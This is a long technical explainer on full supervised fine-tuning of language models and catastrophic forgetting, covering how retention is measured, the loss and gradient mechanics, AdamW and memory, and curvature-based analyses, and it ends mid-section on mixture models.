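# Full fine-tuning of language models on target outputs, and how far it preserves general capabilities

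## What full fine-tuning is and how forgetting is measured

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model and allows every weight to change. Developers use it to teach a model a task, a subject or a style of answering, and it does this well. However, it also tends to weaken abilities that the new training data do not exercise. Researchers call a large decline in these abilities catastrophic forgetting. Some attribute it to the method itself, and others to the settings and training data that are usually used.

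A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine these probabilities, and training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, a developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on requests paired with good answers.

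Suppose a company that sells internet routers wants a chat model for its help desk. It downloads a general instruction-tuned model and gathers a few thousand transcripts of its staff helping customers. Each customer message is a prompt, and each staff reply is a target output. The company then trains the model to give the staff replies a higher probability. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and without a qualifier the term means that training can change all the model's weights.

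Afterwards, the model explains the returns policy correctly and in the house style. But the transcripts contained no French, Python or algebra, and the model used the same weights for those that it now uses for advice about firmware. The starting model is the model just before the company began fine-tuning it. Its general capabilities are whatever it could do outside the help-desk task, and retention is how much of that earlier performance survives.

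The company could have trained fewer weights with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and, in each layer, trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. *LoRA* (2021) reports that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method trains 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and uses a third of the GPU memory.

Reinforcement learning is another option, and it needs no target outputs. The model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

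Reinforcement learning of this kind uses on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the model in its current state. The help-desk transcripts are off-policy data because people wrote them. Several recent papers attribute the forgetting that follows SFT to this difference, but Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

### From addition sums to the alignment tax

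The problem is older than language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 that include a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the second, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the human experiments used for comparison, subjects who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first only gradually.

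French traces the collapse to a single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from its examples, but it also means that learning the twos changes the weights the ones depend on. His review also reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated the interference by first training the network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, because later items then resembled what the network had already learned. A pretrained language model seems to be a network of this kind, which is some reason to expect milder forgetting than in the addition experiment, though no guarantee.

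*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked model outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, but InstructGPT scored lower on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this form of forgetting an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the largest model, with no worked examples in the prompt.

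| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense), % correct | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading), F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage), F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue), F1 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |

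F1 and BLEU both measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered four of these five scores, although the paper presents the tax as an effect of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning started from a separate supervised model whose training mix included 10% pretraining text, so the columns don't show successive stages of one model.

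The last column shows the results after Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of what is now called replay. This recovered much of the lost performance. They also tried to keep the model's outputs close to GPT-3's by strengthening the penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On their smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default strength did not restore the scores.

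### Averages, prediction loss and the frontier

Researchers most often measure forgetting by comparing the average of such benchmark scores before and after training. Joshi and colleagues average accuracy over nine categories: code, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful requests. Such an average is easy to report, but it doesn't measure abilities outside the list. If the router company's model has forgotten Portuguese, none of the nine scores is likely to drop.

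In an average, gains on some benchmarks can also offset losses on others. *InstructReplay* (2026) therefore sets every improvement to zero before averaging the changes across five benchmarks, and also reports the largest single decline. If one benchmark falls by 10 points, another rises by 10 and the rest stay the same, the plain average shows no change, while this measure shows a mean decline of 2 and a worst decline of 10. Because the measure counts only declines, random variation in scores will make an unchanged model appear to have forgotten a little.

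Scores can vary widely between training runs of the same recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one LoRA configuration three times on Greek reasoning data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the initial values of the added weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculated that detecting a true difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 training runs of each. The spread may differ under full fine-tuning, but a drop of two or three points in a single run is still weak evidence of forgetting.

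Forgetting can also be measured without test questions, by tracking the model's loss on pretraining text. This loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token in ordinary documents of the kind it saw in pretraining. If it rises, the model predicts such text less well than before. Ouyang and colleagues tracked this loss while building InstructGPT and used it, together with the loss on the labellers' answers, to choose learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each update. When they mixed in too little pretraining text, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training.

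This measure is smooth and does not depend on whether the model formats its answer correctly, but it is hard to interpret. A model that has learned to write like a help desk will assign lower probability to sarcastic forum posts, so its loss on web text will rise even if it has lost no facts. The lowest possible loss on natural text is also unknown. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this second problem by using an artificial grammar, for which the lowest loss attainable from a given length of context can be calculated exactly.

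These numbers are hard to interpret without also measuring how much the model learned, because a model trained with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing. Researchers therefore plot each training run as a point, with the gain on the new task on one axis and the change in earlier abilities on the other. The runs that no other run beats on both measures form the frontier of the learning-forgetting trade-off. One method is better than another if its frontier lies further out, which is a much stronger claim than saying that one of its runs forgot less.

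Joshi and colleagues give an example of how a single training run can mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools, using two different settings of learning rate and batch size. The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Anyone who picked the run with the higher new-task score would have concluded that SFT causes severe forgetting.

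To choose among runs, they add the gain on the new task to the average change in earlier abilities and pick the run with the highest total. Alternatively, they set a maximum acceptable loss and pick the run with the largest gain within that limit. The sum gives new and old skills equal weight, which may well not match a company's priorities. *InstructReplay* also subtracts forgetting from learning, but it tests other weightings and finds that its conclusions hold as long as forgetting is weighted more than 0.31 times as heavily as learning.

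### Counting answers one by one

Averaging hides losses within a single benchmark as well as across benchmarks. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, so remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They ask the model the same questions before and after training and track each one. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT minus F, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.

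In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions. Across four unrelated tests, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, so comparing average accuracy before and after training would have shown no forgetting.

Forgetting rates depend on the denominator, which differs between papers. Harmon and colleagues divide by all the questions, and Cho and colleagues by those the starting model got right. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and forgets the answers to 15% of all questions, it has lost 18.75% of its correct answers. Both figures are legitimate. For open-ended mathematics, *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026) also counts answers that change from one wrong value to another. These changes don't affect accuracy or either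 transition count, but they are also a sign that training has altered the model's behaviour.

On multiple-choice tests, a model may guess an answer correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A random pick is wrong, on average, k − 1 times for every time it is right. So if accuracy is a, the share of wrong answers is 1 − a and the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). On a four-option test with 80% accuracy, 20% of answers are wrong and about 6.7% are lucky guesses, so the model knows about 73.3% of the answers, which is also the most it could forget.

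Let b be the accuracy after training. Guesswork produces a loss when a lucky hit before training meets an error afterwards, and a gain when an error comes first and a lucky hit follows:

F from chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

BT from chance = (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(k − 1)

The two products are identical, so the correction takes the same amount from losses and gains. (If a result comes out negative, Harmon and colleagues set it to zero.)

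If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, chance accounts for 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2 points, of each change. That leaves 13 points of forgetting and 3 of backward transfer. The difference is still 10 points, the same as the fall in accuracy. The paper's example has the same fall in accuracy and a raw loss of 10%. It gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the paper's formulas give 8%.

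The correction is probably too small, at least where the model keeps most of its knowledge through training. It multiplies the number of correct guesses by the error rate on the whole test, here 30%. But if the model was guessing at a question before training, it is quite likely still guessing afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time.

Suppose the fine-tuned model learned nothing new and lost its knowledge of 13.3% of the questions. It would guess a quarter of those correctly, leaving a loss of 10%. It would also miss three quarters of the 6.7% it had guessed correctly before, which adds another 5% to the loss. And it would correctly guess a quarter of the 20% it had got wrong before, a gain of 5%. These totals match the observed 15% lost and 5% gained, so the 3 points of backward transfer that remain after the correction could be entirely luck. Small corrected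 gains therefore deserve some suspicion, but the corrected loss of 13 points is close to the actual 13.3% in this case.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

Even a perfect correction for guessing would show only that the model used to answer correctly and now does not. Harmon and colleagues say that a model may still have the knowledge behind a lost answer but fail to bring it out, and that many gains probably reflect better access to old knowledge. They found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a Python program, and that other models replied with a number where the test required a letter. A marking script that misses such an answer records it as forgotten.

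The Greek experiment has the same complication. In the run that scored 68.7, the model did not produce the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

In InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning cut the largest model's DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained only the passage and the question. When four example passages with answered questions were added to the prompt, the original GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the fine-tuned model scored 35.9. A few examples made up for the drop, which would be hard to explain if the fine-tuned model had lost the ability to reason over a passage.

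Researchers faced this ambiguity with the small networks too. The earliest studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output differed too much from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring "savings" instead, meaning how quickly the network relearns the old material. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything recovered it after very little retraining. French adds that later work showed not all catastrophic forgetting can be reversed so easily. Researchers now use recovery tests to study the same question in language models.

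## The training objective and the weight update, step by step

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program repeatedly calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the target outputs a low probability. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Any forgetting results from these small changes to the weights.

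### What the loss counts

Suppose a customer of the router company writes that the internet is down, and the staff reply begins "Please restart the gateway". Call the customer's message x and the tokens of the reply y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss for this pair is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the reply. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, given the message and the reply tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Without the minus sign, the sum is the conditional log-likelihood of the reply.

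*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the pretraining loss with some tokens left out. Developers usually leave out the prompt's tokens, which is called masking. The model still receives the customer's message as input but is not trained to predict it. In a conversation with several turns, developers also choose whether to include every staff reply in the loss or only the last one.

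Masking the prompt is more of a convention than a proven optimum. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for prompt and response tokens. The usual weights, zero for the prompt and one for the response, never gave the best average across five benchmarks. The best combination for each model and dataset beat them by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. However, the best of 35 settings will usually beat one fixed in advance even if the differences are random, and three of the 15 gains were below 1%. The largest gain, 20% for Mistral-7B on one dataset, is harder to attribute to chance. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the prompt improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the training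 replies were short.

Developers usually divide the total loss by the number of tokens counted in it. If they do this across the whole dataset, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' formula, a 300-token reply carries 30 times the weight of a 10-token reply. If they average within each reply first, both replies count equally.

Each prediction in the loss depends on the earlier tokens of the staff reply, never on tokens the model has produced. This makes training efficient, because the model can predict every position in the reply in one pass. But as Joshi and colleagues note, the text the model is given in training may not match the text it continues from when it generates a reply. If staff always open with "Good morning" and the model opens with "Hi there!", it has to continue from an opening that no transcript contains.

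### The gradient for one token

The model's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If z is the list of logits and y is the target token, the loss at one position is therefore

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σᵥ exp z(v)

The gradient lists how fast this loss changes as each logit rises. The derivative of the second part with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability. The first part adds −1 for the target only. The gradient is therefore p(y) − 1 for the target y and p(v) for every other token v. To lower the loss, an update raises the target's logit and lowers all the others.

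Suppose that after "Please restart the", the model gives "router" a probability of 0.7, "device" 0.2 and "gateway" 0.1, with no other options. The staff wrote "gateway", so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The table shows the gradient and what happens if we subtract it from the logits once. It also shows the same step for a reply that uses "router", where the loss is only 0.36.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient if the target is "gateway" | Probability after | Gradient if the target is "router" | Probability after |
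|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| router | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.46 | −0.3 | 0.79 |
| device | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| gateway | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The unlikely target moves its own logit three times as far as the likely one does. In general, the distance is 1 minus the target's probability, so tokens the model already predicts well have almost no effect, and most of the change comes from tokens it gave a low probability.

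When the target is "gateway", the probability of "device" rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the logit for "router" falls much further and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Each step takes the most probability from the token that is currently most likely, and some of that probability can go to tokens other than the target.

A low probability may mean that the model lacks something it should learn, or that the target is odd or wrong. The gradient is large in both cases, as *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) points out. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning data with text that a model had generated itself. The fine-tuning data had a prominent cluster of tokens where the model gave the target a low probability and was confident of a different token. They call these "confident conflicts"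 and argue that these tokens produce very large gradients, which overwrite general abilities.

In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues nearly removed the forgetting by masking target tokens that had a low probability because the model was confident in a different token. If these tokens are unusually harmful, the gradient on the logits can explain only a small part of the extra harm. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01. If one rival has the other 0.99, the gradient has a length of about 1.4 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, the length is about 1.0. Confidence in a wrong token therefore adds at most about 40% to the gradient's length. Most of any extra harm must come from how the network converts a gradient on the logits into changes in its weights.

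Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make that connection in *ProFit*. They prove that the length of the gradient on the weights is at least γ(1 − p), where p is the target's probability and γ is a lower bound on how strongly the weights can move the logits in that context. They conclude that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger gradients on the weights. I expect that to hold on average, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because a lower bound on one token's gradient doesn't prevent a more likely token from having a larger one.

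### Forward KL and what the loss omits

So far there has been one correct token. But staff do not all write the same thing, and across many similar conversations the model has to fit a distribution of replies. Let q be the distribution the data come from and p the model's. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the standard identity for the average loss:

−Σ q log p = Σ q log(q/p) − Σ q log q

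The first sum on the right is KL(q‖p), the forward KL from the data to the model. The remainder is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the replies are and does not depend on the model. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the forward KL.

Suppose staff write "gateway" 60% of the time and "router" 40%. With the probabilities from the example, the average loss is 1.52, made up of 0.85 of KL divergence and 0.67 of entropy. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, which reduces the KL divergence to zero and the loss to 0.67.

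A real dataset usually contains each prompt once, with one reply. The loss on that sample can then fall below 0.67, even to zero if the model memorises which customer got which word. This is one reason repeated passes over the same data can be harmful.

The reference in this KL divergence is the data. The starting model supplies only the initial weights and does not appear in the formula. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the dataset, so two sets of weights that predict the help-desk replies equally well have the same loss, even if the model can no longer use French with one of them.

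The loss also gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. "Please restart the router" may be equally good advice, but it counts only to the extent that it appears in the data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard target as a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed token and none on even reasonable alternatives.

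Much of the training signal may therefore concern wording. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into those essential to the reasoning and those a writer could replace. They then measured the probability Qwen3-4B-Base assigned to each token. Essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens, which produce the largest gradients, were replaceable. When they tried the obvious remedy of supplying three reference answers for each prompt, the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, improved slightly, but the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 34.1% to 33.5%.

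### Batches, AdamW and memory

The computer uses the chain rule to carry the gradient on the logits back through the network, layer by layer, which gives a gradient for every weight. It averages these gradients over a batch of examples and then updates the weights once. If the router company has 3,200 transcripts and uses batches of 64, one epoch (one pass through the data) takes 50 updates.

Chatterjee and colleagues used batches of 64 throughout. They trained for five epochs on their smallest dataset of about 1,000 examples, which took about 80 updates, and for one epoch on 150,000 examples from their largest, which took about 2,300. Joshi and colleagues point out that smaller batches mean more updates for a fixed number of epochs, so a model can still learn the task when each update is small.

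Developers generally use lower learning rates in SFT than in pretraining. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model trained with a peak rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. For its successor, Olmo 3, the developers used an SFT rate five to eight times higher than OLMo 2's, partly because they packed several examples into each training sequence.

Simple gradient descent would subtract the learning rate times the gradient from each weight. Most developers instead use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With learning rate η, the update is roughly

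w ← w − η × (m/√v + λw)

The full version also corrects for both averages starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The term λw, called weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero rather than towards its starting value, so it does not directly protect against forgetting. At Chatterjee and colleagues' most common settings, a λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00002, it would shrink a weight by at most 0.02% over 100 updates.

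Dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. On the first update, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so each of these weights moves by the learning rate. Later steps are usually shorter because gradients from different batches partly cancel in m. Doubling the loss would double both m and √v, so the step would barely change. Unlikely tokens therefore affect the update mainly by dominating its direction, while the learning rate mostly sets its size.

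All this takes a lot of memory. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual count of 16 bytes for each weight, which *SlideDP* (2026) breaks down as follows:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the model computes with
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for AdamW's two averages

Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB of memory, excluding the intermediate results of processing each batch. Holding the 16-bit weights alone takes 14 GB. *ChunkFT* (2026) assumes 32-bit gradients, which brings the total to 18 bytes per weight, or 126 GB.

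Fine-tuning would often fail without the 32-bit copy. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers nearest to 0.02 are about 0.0001 away. Rounding would therefore erase an update of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02.

### How one example changes other answers

The loss has no term for prompts outside the data, but the update still affects them, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The simplest case is a network in which training changes only the last layer. That layer multiplies a matrix W by a list of numbers h(x), the network's internal representation of the text so far. If g is the gradient on the logits for a training prompt x, then one step of gradient descent changes W by −η g h(x)ᵀ. For another prompt x′, the logits change by

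−η g × (h(x) · h(x′))

The other prompt gets the same push on its logits, scaled by the overlap between the two representations.

Suppose the next word in a woodworking question should be "router", meaning the power tool, and the model gives "router" a probability of 0.90, "device" 0.08 and "gateway" 0.02. If this prompt's overlap with the help-desk prompt is half the help-desk prompt's overlap with itself, its logits move half as far as in the earlier example. "Router" falls to 0.86 and "gateway" doubles to 0.04. The model has become slightly worse at woodworking without being trained on it. If the two prompts had no overlap, these probabilities would not have changed.

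Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this reasoning to networks in which every weight can change. After one step of gradient descent on x, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens for x′ change by

Δ log p(· | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x) + terms of order η²

G is the gradient on the logits for the training example, which is the prediction minus the target. K takes the place of the overlap. It is a matrix calculated by multiplying the gradients of the two prompts' logits with respect to all the weights, and it is large when the same weights affect both prompts' logits. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, with each token weighted by its probability. In the first example, "device" became more probable because its logit fell by 0.2 while the average fell by 0.44. For a reply with many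 tokens, the effects of all its positions add up, and K depends on the reply so far as well as on the prompt.

This formula does not depend on the right answer for x′. Whether the change helps or harms the other prompt depends on how the network represents the two. In practice, it often helps. For example, training on a few thousand transcripts improves the model's replies to customers whose exact messages it has never seen. Both this benefit and the damage come through K.

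Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other 4s and for 9s that look similar. The formula describes a single training step. To extend it to a whole training run, they assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They report checking this assumption for both the digit network and language models.

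They then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various other responses to 500 of the same prompts. The preferred answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of those answers, which the models never saw in training, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.

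Their explanation is that the training signal also raises the probability of similar text, but that G shrinks as the model learns to predict the targets well. Meanwhile, the targets take up a growing share of the probability, and because the total must sum to one, less is left for other text. Different wordings therefore gain some probability early in training, even though the loss has no term for them, but lose it if training continues long enough.

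By contrast, the probability of answers to other questions in the training set kept rising, even when the model was given the wrong question. Comparable answers from outside the training set became more probable only briefly, so learning the general style doesn't fully explain the rise. Ren and Sutherland suggest this effect could explain some hallucinations after fine-tuning, where a model answers one question with facts that belong to another. This is plausible, but a rise in the probability of a whole answer doesn't show that the model would produce it.

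Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, looked at what models produced. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. They then trained a model on one text at a time. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Prompts about unrelated subjects, such as countries or jobs, were much less affected, as one would expect if influence depends on similarity.

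The probability that the model gave a keyword in its original text before training predicted whether the keyword would spread to other contexts. Keywords that started below about one in 1,000 tended to spread, and those that started above it rarely did. The size of the first gradient cannot explain this threshold, because 1 − p is almost the same for a probability of one in 1,000 as for one in 100,000. The total change in log-odds is a more likely explanation. Raising a token to even odds takes a shift of 6.9 from one in 1,000 and 11.5 from one in 100,000, and each step also moves the logits for related prompts.

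In these experiments, Sun and colleagues put the same text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, so it made up an eighth of the training data in those batches. A single odd transcript among the router company's 3,200 would have far less influence than this repeated text, but a phrase that staff use in every reply could have more.

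## What mathematical analysis says about forgetting

Ren and Sutherland's formula gives the effect of one small update on one other prompt. To analyse a whole fine-tuning run, researchers have mostly used two simpler models. The first estimates how much the loss on pretraining text rises when the weights change. The second omits the weights and calculates which mixture of old and new behaviour gives the lowest fine-tuning loss.

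### Distance and curvature

Let θ be the starting weights, Δθ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on pretraining text. If the change is small, then

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the pretraining loss. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If pretraining ended at a minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and only the last term remains:

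forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in each. The move in the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5, while the move in the second raises it by only 0.005. The weights would have to move ten times as far in the second direction to raise the loss by the same amount, so the distance they move is a poor guide to forgetting unless the direction is also known.

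Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the largest curvature in any direction to put an upper limit on forgetting. They note that this limit is probably loose for large networks. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, one with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 1. The average curvature is about 1.1, so a move of 0.1 in a random direction raises the loss by about 0.0055 on average, while the upper limit is 0.5. However, the fine-tuning data determine the direction of the move, which may well be one with high curvature.

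Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the importance of curvature by training small networks on two image tasks in succession, using settings that favoured either flat or sharp minima. With sharp settings for both tasks, the forgetting score was 19.4. Using flat settings for only the second task reduced it to 12.5, and using them for only the first reduced it to 4.8. This fits the formula, in which H is the curvature at the end of the first task. But settings such as dropout and the learning rate change more than curvature, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

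Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, derive a more concrete version for a single layer. After several approximations to H, they estimate forgetting as

½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weight matrix, x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text, and E is an average over that text. A change to the matrix is harmless if the layer still gives the same outputs on pretraining text. For a single update to the last layer, ΔW is −η g h(x)ᵀ, as in the help-desk example. The estimate is then proportional to the average squared overlap between the help-desk prompt and pretraining text.

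The quadratic formula also suggests why gentle fine-tuning might cause little forgetting. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss on the new task has a nonzero gradient, so a small change in the weights lowers it roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Halving the change therefore halves the gain but cuts forgetting to a quarter. This advantage depends on the gradient of the pretraining loss being zero. Otherwise, forgetting can also be proportional to the size of the change, and halving the change may reduce learning and forgetting equally.

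### Is the pretraining gradient near zero?

Gradients often grow during pretraining, which at first sight is evidence against this. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows a pretraining run of a 120-million-weight model in which the gradient's size more than doubled towards the end. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that gradients tend to grow under most optimizers with two common learning-rate schedules. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports late growth in the attention layers of a 1.2-billion-weight model.

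But these measurements come from individual batches. At a minimum of the pretraining loss, the gradients for different texts cancel out across the whole pretraining distribution, but a single batch is too small for them to cancel fully. Defazio notes that the resulting noise dominates the measured gradient size in language models, so the measured size should not approach zero even near a minimum.

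He attributes the late growth to weight decay and normalisation layers. Normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights, so halving the weights doubles the gradient without changing any prediction. Halving the weights also quadruples the curvature, which is another reason not to rely on distance alone. A direct test would average the gradient over a large sample of pretraining text and compare ∇L · Δθ with the quadratic term.

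The gradient matters most in flat directions. If the weights move by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 1, a slope of 0.05 contributes as much to the change in loss as the curvature does. With a curvature of 100, the slope would have to be 5 to contribute equally. Ignoring the gradient is therefore safest in the directions where the formula predicts the most damage.

Even if the gradient were exactly zero, that would hold only for the average loss over all pretraining text. Suppose a small change to the weights raises the loss on French text by 0.1 and lowers the loss on an equal amount of Python code by 0.1. The average doesn't change, but the model has become worse at French, in proportion to how far the weights moved. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore makes a narrower assumption, that the starting model is at a local optimum for the abilities to be retained.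 This is hard to guarantee for every ability a user might care about.

The router company has a further problem because instruction tuning has already moved its starting model away from the pretraining minimum. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) gives a version of the formula that includes the gradient and the interaction between successive moves. If instruction tuning moved the weights by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, it raised the pretraining loss by 0.5. Another move of 0.1 in the same direction adds 1.5, three times as much as the first. Moving back by 0.1 instead would undo the original increase.

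### Predictions over a whole run

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the quadratic formula on models with 60 million weights that they had fine-tuned on code. For each run, they used the actual change in the weights to predict the pretraining loss, then compared the prediction with the real loss. The prediction was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the loss at high ones, and it was less accurate for models pretrained for longer.

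The formula therefore worked as a rough upper limit in these experiments, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. The formula also requires the final change in the weights, so it can help explain forgetting after a run but can't predict it beforehand. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning increased with the length of pretraining, the basis of one explanation for why heavily pretrained models can forget more.

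Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict whether a model would forget individual facts. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, using LoRA and plain gradient descent. For each fact, they tracked the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. They nudged the weights in several directions, measured how each margin changed, and built a linear model from the results.

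At the learning rate they mainly used, this model predicted the effects of new nudges well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting all failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the predictive model on. They also prove that two systems can match exactly near the starting point, in slope, curvature and any number of higher derivatives, and still behave differently further away.

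Su and Zhang could still limit the risk for facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little during the run compared with their margin. That limit held in all 112 test conditions. The figure of 18 may not apply to full fine-tuning with AdamW, but the quadratic formula has the same basic weakness, because it also relies on derivatives at the starting point. The formula may work better for the average loss than for single facts, since averaging over a lot of text smooths out abrupt changes.

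### A mixture of old and new behaviour

The second approach treats the model as a mixture of two behaviours. Chen and colleagues introduced it in a simulation, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove several theorems about it. If β is the share of probability that remains on the old behaviour, then

model = β × old + (1 − β) × new

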